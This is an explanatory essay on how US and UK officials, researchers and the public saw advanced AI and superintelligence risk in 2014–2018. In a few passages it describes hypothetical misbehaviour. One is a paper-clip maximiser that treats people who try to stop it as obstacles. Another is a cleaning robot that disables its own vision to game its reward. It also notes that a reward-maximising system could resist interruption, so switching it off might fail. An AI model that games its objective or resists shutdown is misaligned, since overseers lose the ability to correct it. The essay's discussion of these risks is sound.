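# How officials and the public saw advanced AI in the mid-2010s, and what difference it made

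## What AI could do in the mid-2010s and who was warning about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things people use their intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a game. In the mid-2010s (2014 to 2018), several governments wrote their first policy papers on AI, and pollsters began to ask the public about it regularly. Most of the officials expected machines with the full range of human abilities to arrive decades later, if ever, and saw little reason to take them into account in current policy. Large minorities of the public told pollsters they feared such machines.

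In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The capabilities of AI systems then grew rapidly, and were still doing so at the end of 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, an expert panel that reviewed those years concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would stand, and that risks once seen as pure science fiction were now emerging. AI100, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, convenes a new panel every five years. Its first panel's report, published in September 2016, is one of the fullest accounts of what specialists believed at the time.

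Whether governments acted early may have depended on what officials and the public already believed about AI. A fair judgment has to start with what AI could do at the time, because an official who dismissed a danger in 2016 may have read the evidence correctly.

### What deep learning had achieved by 2016

Most of the new interest came from progress in deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. It learns to recognise a cat from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and use a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each connection contributed to the error. They then adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. After enough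 repetitions, the network can label pictures it was not trained on. The basic idea was decades old by 2016, but faster chips, huge collections of images from the internet and better algorithms had made it work.

Computer vision gained the most. In AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, the 2016 panel noted that computers could for the first time do some narrowly defined visual classification tasks better than people. Speech recognition had become an everyday product, and Google reported that people spoke a fifth of their mobile searches. DeepMind, a Google-owned company in London, had combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

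Progress outside these areas was limited. Robots could find their way around a building where nothing moved, but handling objects was still a research problem, partly because nobody had large labelled data sets for robots to learn from. Researchers were only beginning to move from programs that reacted to stock requests to ones that could hold a conversation. Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee observed in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that translation programs had improved but struggled with syntax and did not understand what they translated.

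Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot made the Roomba floor cleaner, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that a network might learn to pick out videos with cats in them and still have no notion that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. The Roomba could slow down before an obstacle and circle over a dirty patch until it was clean, but it did not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, also gave a mixed account in *AI, People, and Society* (2017). He described "surprising jumps" in pattern recognition but wrote that many human abilities still mystified scientists.

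For policymakers, the most telling limit was the work each new skill required. The first AI100 panel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that every application took "years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". A team with a champion Go program would have had to start a second project to get a program that could read an X-ray. Extending that pattern forward meant forecasting a long series of separate products, such as cars, medical devices and trading software, each with its own risks and its own regulator, which is roughly what most officials forecast.

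### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system that does one kind of task. A spam filter is narrow AI, and so was AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), did not exist in the mid-2010s. In 2016, White House officials defined it as a notional future system that would behave at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". For example, a single program could learn accountancy, draft a treaty and plan a laboratory experiment as well as the people who do those jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduced the definition in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Researchers' surveys often use a related term, high-level machine intelligence, for machines that match or beat people at almost all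 tasks, though the exact wording varies between surveys and affects the answers.

Superintelligence is further off still. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any computer system that far exceeds human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that could out-invent every human research team in every field and out-negotiate every government would be superintelligent.

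### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The worry dated back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, which could in turn design a better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. If Good was right, superintelligence might soon follow general AI, and people would have little time to correct mistakes.

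Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its best-known example is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips. The machine diverts resources from everything else to make more of them. People who try to stop it become an obstacle, because it has to keep running to make more paper clips. The damage comes from a badly chosen goal together with great ability, and doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

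The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the same concern to a wider readership in May 2014 with an article in *The Independent*, written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and two more physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In the short term its effects would depend on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the general lack of preparation to being told that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on. This comparison makes much of their case, because in it they accept that the event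 may be decades away but deny that this is a reason to wait.

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was blunter. On 24 October 2014 an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium asked him about AI, and he replied that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", Silicon Republic reported. He also called for international regulation. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) took its headline from another of his comments, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Within three days the *Washington Post*, *Time* and *Fortune* had carried the demon remark. Hawking soon told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", which Scientific American later repeated.

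The open letter that followed in January 2015 was much milder. Tegmark had helped found the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with dangers to humanity. The institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The letter came out on 11 January, the date on Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more signed later. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for research of the kind the letter proposed.

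A signature on the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is poor evidence that the signatory feared superintelligence. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not occur in it, which may surprise readers who know it only from that winter's headlines. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hardly anyone in the field could object to that, and the prominent names range from Bostrom, Hawking and Musk to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni and three other signatories, Erik Brynjolfsson, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes, did not contradict the letter when they sat on the AI100 panel that in 2016 found "no cause for concern that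 AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

### The researchers who thought the fears misplaced

Less than three weeks after Musk's remark, Brooks told people to relax, saying it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of intelligence, sorting inputs into classes, for progress towards a being with intentions. Faster computers would not close that gap, he argued, just as they had not been enough to make aircraft land on a branch like a bird. Engineers had first needed a long time to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks also argued that an AI that meant to harm people would have to understand them well enough to outwit them, and nobody knew how to build one that could.

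Part of Brooks's argument does not apply to Bostrom, whose paper-clip machine has no malice. The point about understanding does apply, since a machine that cannot model people cannot outmanoeuvre them, and no machine in 2014 came close to doing so. Brooks was weaker on dates. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions were no different from non-experts' and that there was a strong tendency to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which would make his own figure of "a few hundred years" a guess too.

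Other researchers objected to the alarm but still wanted the problem studied. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, took this position with Horvitz in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). They saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, and thought that an intelligence explosion was inconsistent with what computer scientists knew about the limits of computation, because some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a cleverer program can do little better on them. They thought most of the effort should go to near-term problems, such as software bugs, cyberattacks, confused handovers between a machine and its human operator, and machines that carry out instructions too literally. But they also asked for deeper study of how people might lose control of AI, even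 if the risk was small and distant. They wrote that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, the professional bodies were more dismissive. Stephen Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it, and that successes such as AlphaGo had given people a false impression of general ability. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that superhuman AI was decades away, if it ever came, and complained that the media preferred "celebrity non-experts". That complaint applied to Musk and Hawking but not to Russell. The profession was also less united than the two submissions implied. In a survey that White House officials cited that year, half the researchers who answered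 gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040.

Several sceptics thought fear of AI would do damage. The first AI100 panel warned that a suspicious public could slow the technology or drive it underground, obstructing the research that would make it safe. The AI researcher Andrew Ng reputedly compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Although their debate was heated, the two camps asked governments for similar things. The open letter called for safety research, and so did Smith, who proposed a publicly funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Musk, unlike the others, wanted regulation. An official who followed both sides closely in 2016 could therefore have funded some research, regulated nothing, and believed the experts approved.

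### From warning to policy, and the evidence for what people believed

Early action is a measure that a government adopts before the harm it addresses has occurred or before the technology works, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that no army yet possesses. Agenda-setting is the process by which officials come to treat some conditions, but not many others, as problems that government must address. This process depends a great deal on the issue frame, which is the aspect of a subject that people focus on when they discuss it. Musk spoke of AI as a danger, while MPs and economists spoke of it mostly as a source of growth and a threat to jobs, and strategists would soon speak of a contest between states. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws officials' attention to a problem, such as an accident at a nuclear power station.

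Knowing whether perceptions shaped any of this requires knowing what they were, and the surviving evidence is of uneven quality. Official documents are the easiest to find. A report shows what a group was willing to endorse, which matters because later officials cite it and it influences budgets, but it does not show what each member believed. The first AI100 panel, an expert body that wrote its report much as an official group would, agreed that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future". Brooks, who had written that such machines were centuries away, sat on that panel, but someone who expected them in thirty years could have agreed to the same wording.

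Testimony and speeches bring the reader closer to one person's thinking. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, President Barack Obama guessed that general AI was "three decades, five decades" away, wondered whether it would come at all, and saw some prudence in watching for signs of it. Committees tend to edit such a mixture of doubt and caution into a single position. But speakers fit their words to the audience, witnesses before a parliamentary committee answer the questions its members choose to ask, and neither speeches nor testimony binds a government. Musk made his remark about a demon in reply to an audience question, and it is better evidence of his alarm than of a worked-out policy.

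Opinion polls are the only source that covers the general public. Many respondents had never considered the question before, so a small change of wording, from "robots" to "artificial intelligence" or "machines smarter than humans", can change the result. Someone who says they are very worried about AI may also never mention it to a politician or change their vote over it. Polls are more informative when pollsters ask similar samples the same question some years apart, because a shift between two such polls is unlikely to come from the wording.

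## The White House review of 2016 and what Washington said next

American officials worked out their position on advanced AI largely in public, over about five months. In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on it, including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the CIA, and its jobs included tracking progress in the technology. Meanwhile the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff, sought outside advice.

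### How the White House gathered advice

The office held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, and more than 2,000 people attended. The review's report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the workshops' subjects as law and governance, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and the economy.

The safety workshop met in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke there. He was the first author of a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the makers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This is the same fault as in Bostrom's paper-clip machine, a badly specified goal, but on the scale of an ordinary product-safety problem. The robot may also put a wet mop into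 an electrical outlet while experimenting with better ways of mopping. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that AI programs were too opaque for anyone to predict their failures by inspection. He argued that the best protection for now was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each, though such tests protect people only from outcomes somebody has thought of.

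In June the office also published a request for information, which drew 161 responses before it closed on 22 July. The commenters broadly agreed that wide-ranging regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that stage, and agencies should adapt their existing rules.

### What outsiders wrote about long-term risk

MIRI published a selection of the responses that dealt with safety and the distant future. They show how widely the respondents who raised these subjects disagreed, but because MIRI selected them, they can't tell us how many of the 161 respondents cared about the subject.

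Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, asked for research rather than rules. He listed four topics that he called "shovel ready":

- how to keep a learning system on course when people can seldom check its work
- how to remove its incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop it from taking its objective so literally that it does damage
- how to infer what people want when they do not say so directly and are not perfectly rational

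Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, argued that public money could help researchers start on the problem early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote that people who worried about rogue AI mistakenly imagined that machines could acquire sentience and a will of their own, when AI was a human-designed technology that worked within limits people set. Nate Soares of MIRI had in effect answered him in a submission to the same request. Soares wrote that researchers were worried about systems that "may pursue their programmed goals all too well", not about machines that woke up and rebelled. Day's main objection was therefore to a claim that the safety researchers were not making, though he was right that people could misuse AI by accident or on purpose.

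Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better argument. He wrote that narrow AI, such as search engines and virtual assistants, was already improving people's lives, and that the mere possibility of superintelligence should not blind officials to that. He also argued that because nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, officials should not talk about it as a known danger. This is good advice about language but weaker advice about preparation, since a risk that nobody can quantify may be large. Hagemann also took comfort from OpenAI, which he saw as evidence that the private sector was ahead of government on the serious questions. OpenAI had promised to work unconstrained by any need for financial return, but it created a profit-making arm in 2019.

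People who worried more about superintelligence did not always want more regulation. Stephen Smith's submission for the AAAI dismissed Bostrom's idea of superintelligence but contained one of the most interventionist ideas in MIRI's selection. Smith wrote that automated systems can make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can follow, and that financial traders were already in an "arms race" for speed. He asked government to consider limiting speed and scale in some settings so that people could stay in control. Soares took superintelligence far more seriously than Smith did, but recommended against broad regulation.

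### The conclusions of October 2016

The report came out in October with a covering letter from John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer. They wrote that machines with broad intelligence equal to a person's were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. In the main text, the officials described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and endorsed what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". They also described Good's intelligence explosion and wrote that it could leave people without control of their destiny at best, and extinct at worst, but they concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

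The 23 recommendations reflect that judgment. Several concern self-driving cars, drones and air traffic, and others call for open data, technically trained staff, ethics teaching, and proof that software used in decisions about individuals is fair. None mentions superintelligence. The closest is a request that the subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones, including signs that general AI was getting close. No recommendation specifies an amount of funding, and only one has a deadline, for a second report on jobs by the end of the year. Most of the work would fall to whoever won the presidential election in November.

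The people most worried about superintelligence did not protest. MIRI called the result "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable.

### Would the policies have been the same either way?

The officials based their conclusion partly on the date and partly on the argument that the government did not need to settle whether the fears were justified, because the answer would hardly change what it should do. The full argument, including a last step they left unstated, is as follows.

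1. Superintelligent machines, if they are possible at all, are decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for them is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to pay for research on more capable ones.
3. The government has good reason to do those things even if superintelligence never arrives.
4. The right policies for the near and medium term are therefore "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
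5. A question whose answer would not change what the government does should not drive its policy.

The form of the argument is sound. A homeowner with a rotten roof does not need to know whether a severe storm will come in thirty years, because the roof needs replacing anyway. The storm matters only if it would require a different roof or work that takes longer than the warning time.

The argument holds up well for research topics. The maker of a cleaning robot and a person who fears superintelligence both want a machine that people can interrupt and that does not exploit loopholes in its objective, so Bostrom's four topics were worth funding on either view. The argument also holds for existing security flaws, since a hospital with a flaw in its network needs to fix it this year, regardless of who might exploit it later.

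The White House's argument is less convincing on how much to spend, and on what. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the National Science and Technology Council wanted steady growth, especially in basic and long-term work, but set no share for safety. Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. That view is sensible if superintelligence is a fantasy, but if the fears are justified, money that speeds up the whole field also leaves less time to make AI safe, and a government would care a good deal about which kind of research it funded. Few of the worried respondents pressed this point in 2016. The Future of Life Institute had written that the way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up the wisdom,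 not to hold back the technology, and Hagemann quoted the passage with approval.

The harder cases are measures that take years to prepare, such as building expertise inside government. The officials wrote that agencies needed technical experts in senior posts, and suggested temporary exchanges with universities as one way to find them. An aviation regulator needs people who understand drones whether or not the fears about superintelligence are right, so in this respect the policies do look the same. But experts hired to certify drones and cars would not be studying general AI, which would have no single use and so no obvious regulator. The report contains no proposal for a staff to examine it. A government that took the fears seriously would have had a reason to start building one early, because it could not recruit and train the staff within a few months of discovering the need.

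The officials came closest to acting on the long-term worry in their recommendations on monitoring. Besides the reports on milestones, they wanted the government to watch progress abroad and industry to keep it informed. They recognized that most laboratories published their findings, but that competition might make them more secretive and their progress harder to follow. Yet the arrangement they recommended was voluntary, so companies could stop sharing information whenever they chose. That hardly mattered if the fears were unfounded, but if they were justified, the time to get a legal right to the information was while companies still had little to hide. The officials also attached no action to the milestones, so a future president might learn that one had passed and have no plan for responding.

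International agreement takes the longest of all. The officials recommended a strategy for international engagement and more exchange of information on research. They listed six countries with which the United States had discussed AI, namely Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, but not China. Exchanging information is probably enough for a technology that promises growth and a few shared problems. But if a technology might escape control, governments would need to agree on limits and on ways to check that others were keeping to them. Soares had already suggested multinational collaborations to discourage a race.

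If such an agreement takes ten years to negotiate and clear signs of general AI appear five years before it arrives, a government that waits for the signs will be five years late, whether general AI comes in 2035 or in 2095. How far away general AI is matters less than whether the warning leaves enough time to prepare, but the officials' case for waiting dealt almost entirely with how far away it was. They had reason to doubt even that part of their case. In their own footnotes they put expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, a wide range for a consensus, and cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years out "rarely better than coin-flips".

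The officials wrote that fears of superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy, and their argument supports that. They also made the stronger claim that such fears should have little impact, which follows only if expertise, monitoring and diplomacy can wait. They don't deserve much blame for missing this, because the researchers who were most afraid had mainly asked for research money and had advised against broad regulation.

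Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, did ask for a different policy. He objected that the White House had greatly underestimated the impact of AI. The officials had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the advance of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He reasoned that because minds have a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He predicted that rich people would buy the most intelligent machines and use them to get richer, and that everyone else would be unable to follow the discussions in which the important decisions were made.

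Hibbard's premise shows at most that such machines are possible. It does not give a date or justify the word "inevitably". He also suspected the officials of playing AI down to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence, and the officials had themselves printed the word "extinct". His proposal is more useful than his forecast. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful systems around the world, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The officials had asked for transparency mainly in software that state and local agencies bought with federal grants. Problems such as biased bail software would not justify a worldwide detection programme, so the case for one depends on whether the larger fears about AI are at least partly right.

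### Obama's case for leaving it to later generations

Obama made a related argument himself in an interview with Joi Ito, who ran a technology laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*. They met at the White House in August 2016, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. *Wired* put the interview online on 12 October, MIT News reported. The covering letter of the White House report has the same date.

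When Dadich raised the warnings of Musk and Bostrom, Obama turned to nearer dangers. He thought a program that could master Go was not far from one that could maximise profits on the New York Stock Exchange, and that whoever had it first might bring the market down. He said someone might also build a program whose only job was to obtain the nuclear codes. In the exchange that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he said he had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile groups breaking into systems.

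He left general AI to others because he thought they would have time. He guessed that it would take thirty or fifty years, and said that if people watched for signs of it over that time, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

This depends on general AI being far away, on visible signs that it is coming, and on people being able to act on those signs. Ito thought there would be signs, because general AI would need "a dozen or two different breakthroughs" and one could watch for each of them. But he had just told Obama that a few people gave it a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years. If they were right, the generation already in office would have to deal with it. The signs might also be hidden, since laboratories might stop publishing, as the White House officials had said.

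The weakest step in this argument is from seeing the problem to acting on it. A later government can respond only with the experts, legal powers and agreements it inherits or can assemble in time, so leaving the problem to the next generation works best if this one starts on the parts that take longest. Obama partly conceded this when Dadich asked about an arms race. He said that international norms and means of verification for cybersecurity, "and AI in particular", were in their infancy, and that America, as the leading cyber power, should offer to restrain itself if others would do the same.

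He also joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out when general AI was about to happen. Many people seriously believed something similar. Two submissions to his own government explain why it might not work. Bostrom's included the problem that a system built to maximise its future reward has an incentive to resist being interrupted. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that as AI systems became more effective, competition for efficiency would push people to depend on them and hand over control. By the time anyone wanted to shut a system down, hospitals and banks might depend on it.

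### The Senate's first hearing on AI

Congress took up AI on 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists five witnesses, including Horvitz, Moore and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired the hearing.

Senator Ted Cruz opened what he called the first congressional hearing on AI with the Industrial Revolution and Henry Ford's assembly line. His prepared remarks, published by his office in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, are mostly about economic growth and competition with other countries. He cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and warned that losing the lead to China, Russia or others could harm national security.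 The prepared remarks do not mention superintelligence.

According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), Cruz mentioned Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk's worry about "summoning the demon" was justified. The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat, and Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" at best. They also agreed that it was time to start thinking about the problem, and Horvitz said that imagining bad outcomes could help prevent them. The conversation then returned to research budgets and skills. Moore's main worry was the need to train a million high-school students for the industry.

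Brockman gave the senators the widest range of dates. According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), he said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to deal with questions people could answer now. An official could take that as permission to wait or as a warning that there might be only ten years left. Neither The Register's account nor CRA's mentions a senator asking what Washington would have to do if general AI were ten years away.

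Brockman's written testimony was bolder. "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones," he told the senators, seven weeks after the White House had described a chasm between the two. *Statement of Greg Brockman* used "general" for systems with "suites of different capabilities" that could improvise when they ran into trouble, while the White House meant a machine as good as a person at every kind of mental work. A system could therefore meet Brockman's definition long before it met the White House's. He still described the direction of research quite differently from the White House, and this led him to make practical requests. Because old tests measured one skill at a time, he wanted the government to sponsor new ones for systems with many skills. He also asked it to invest in monitoring the whole field and forecasting its progress, and to have its experts meet industry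 regularly to say what they needed to know. Brockman also urged caution about excitement, since advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades".

His requests matched the monitoring recommendations in the White House report, and he cited them. He was asking for early action at modest cost, on behalf of a company with an interest in the field's success. But the senators mainly saw AI as a contest with other countries, which made more spending on AI the natural response to progress.

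### Mnuchin's radar screen and Musk's appeal to the governors

The Obama administration published its second report, on AI and jobs, in December. Its tone was more urgent than anything in the first. The Executive Office of the President wrote that "aggressive policy action will be needed" to help the Americans who lost out and to spread the benefits of automation to everyone.

Three months later the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, took the opposite view. In an interview before an audience on 24 March 2017, Mike Allen of the news site Axios asked him about AI and employment. Mnuchin said that AI taking over American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen suggested seven more years, Mnuchin replied, "I think it's 50 or 100 more years" (Boyle, *Treasury chief downplays AI impact on jobs*, 2017). He added that he was optimistic and not at all worried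 about robots displacing people in the near future (Axios, *Mnuchin*, 2017).

Economists and computer scientists harshly criticised Mnuchin's remark. Lawrence Summers, who had held Mnuchin's job under President Bill Clinton, compared his view to climate change denial. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had studied automation and work for years, told GeekWire (2017) that the remark was "utterly shocking". That same week, the consultancy PwC had estimated that 38 per cent of American jobs were at risk from automation within about 15 years. *Will US workers lose jobs to robots?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited this figure alongside Mnuchin's. PwC's estimate covers jobs that machines might be able to do and is not a forecast of unemployment.

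One notable defence of Mnuchin came from Fortune's *CEO Daily* (2017), which concluded from the video that he had been talking about general, human-like intelligence, which many experts did think was 50 years away or more. Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017) supports this reading, reporting that Mnuchin did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used "real technology we have today". If he meant general intelligence, his dates were not far from the White House's "at least decades".

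This defence makes his forecast more reasonable, but it doesn't answer Allen's question, which was about jobs. A self-driving truck can put a driver out of work whatever its software is called. By reserving the term AI for machines that did not yet exist, Mnuchin could treat the whole subject as half a century away, including technology already on the road. The Treasury had held a seat on the subcommittee that wrote the 2016 report, so he could have learned the narrower meaning from his own department. One remark in a morning interview is weak evidence of an administration's views, but it does show that a senior official could discuss AI the following spring without having absorbed much of the earlier review.

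In July 2017 Musk tried another group of officials, telling the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation and that people would not react properly until they saw robots killing people in the street. He said governments usually regulate after a disaster and a public outcry, which would be too late with AI.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was unpersuaded. He was surprised that a businessman wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with, and asked what policymakers should do beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk had no rule to propose. He answered that a new agency should first learn what AI companies were doing and write rules only once it understood. The White House had recommended much of this monitoring nine months earlier, but it had relied on companies to volunteer what they knew,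 while Musk wanted a regulator to do the monitoring.

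## The House of Commons inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said it held an inquiry into AI because the government had been unable to produce a statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee, a cross-party group of British MPs who examine how the government uses science, had been asking ministers for brief statements of this kind on particular policies.

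The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The MPs invited evidence on jobs and skills, on whether Britain was exploiting the technology's economic potential, on research funding, and on social, legal and ethical issues, but did not list general AI. They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses at two hearings, on 24 May and 28 June. By coincidence, the White House held its first workshop on the day of the first hearing and its safety workshop on the day of the second. Most of the witnesses did research in robotics or machine learning, funded it, or worked for companies with an interest in it, and none was a minister.

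Three of the MPs also visited DeepMind's London offices on 6 June and questioned two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They heard about AlphaGo and about an app for spotting kidney injury in hospital patients, which they noted did not use AI. They also heard about "safe exploration", the problem of keeping an AI system from doing harm while it experiments, such as a cleaning robot that tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

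### The hearing of 24 May

The chair, the Conservative MP Nicola Blackwood, raised general AI in her first question. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May records that she contrasted Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was still decades away, and asked Nick Jennings what was realistic. Jennings sat on a Royal Society working group on machine learning and had until recently been a government chief scientific adviser. He said that narrow AI was already in everyone's smartphone but that general AI, the kind in films, was "an extremely long way away". He did not think public discussion could wait that long. He said people should start learning the facts now, and cited the Warnock inquiry into IVF as a model.

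Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question. He wanted to know whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control as Skynet does, and if not, why not. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, answered that too much science fiction would distract MPs from jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime, because researchers did not know how to build it. Stringer then asked about the more distant future. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, replied that the future was notoriously difficult to predict, and Stringer pointed out that Nelson was not ruling it out. Nelson then said that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". Nobody asked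 him what proper regulation would involve, and Stringer moved on to productivity.

Jim Dowd, also Labour, asked whether engineers could build in a rule like the one in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots must put not harming people ahead of any other instruction. It was a good question, because Bostrom's worry was largely about whether any such rule would hold in a machine far more capable than its makers. Buckingham called Asimov's laws "awesome", said the stories explore how they fail, and then stopped because he was starting to ramble. Nelson mentioned five principles that a research-council workshop had written to replace the laws, but was reluctant to recite them from memory. Neither man said whether engineers could do what Dowd had asked. Blackwood offered to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss" and thanked the panel.

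The films probably affected the answers. Asked about *Terminator*, a witness could truthfully reply that nothing like it was near. The panel thought a machine revolt too remote to discuss, but it took seriously a related worry that Dowd had raised earlier in the session without mentioning a film. Dowd had asked how the makers of a machine that keeps learning after they have finished with it can ensure that it learns what they intended. Stephen Muggleton, representing the AAAI, said that engineers needed a way to find the exact point of failure so that they could retrain the system. Jennings said that engineers could already prove that software that stays the same would do certain things and never do others, but that proving this for software that adapts was something "we do not really know how to do in its general form". Nelson agreed that it was a fundamental scientific problem.

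### Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, appeared next. He was the only one of the 12 witnesses who came to speak about the long-term future of AI. Richard Moyes sat beside him, representing Article 36, a group that wanted new international law on autonomous weapons. The government thought new law was unnecessary.

Blackwood asked them how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said that it was extremely hard to be confident, but that several surveys of AI researchers had produced surprisingly similar results. The average expert thought AI had an even chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of doing so within the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but that they know the technology better than outsiders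 do.

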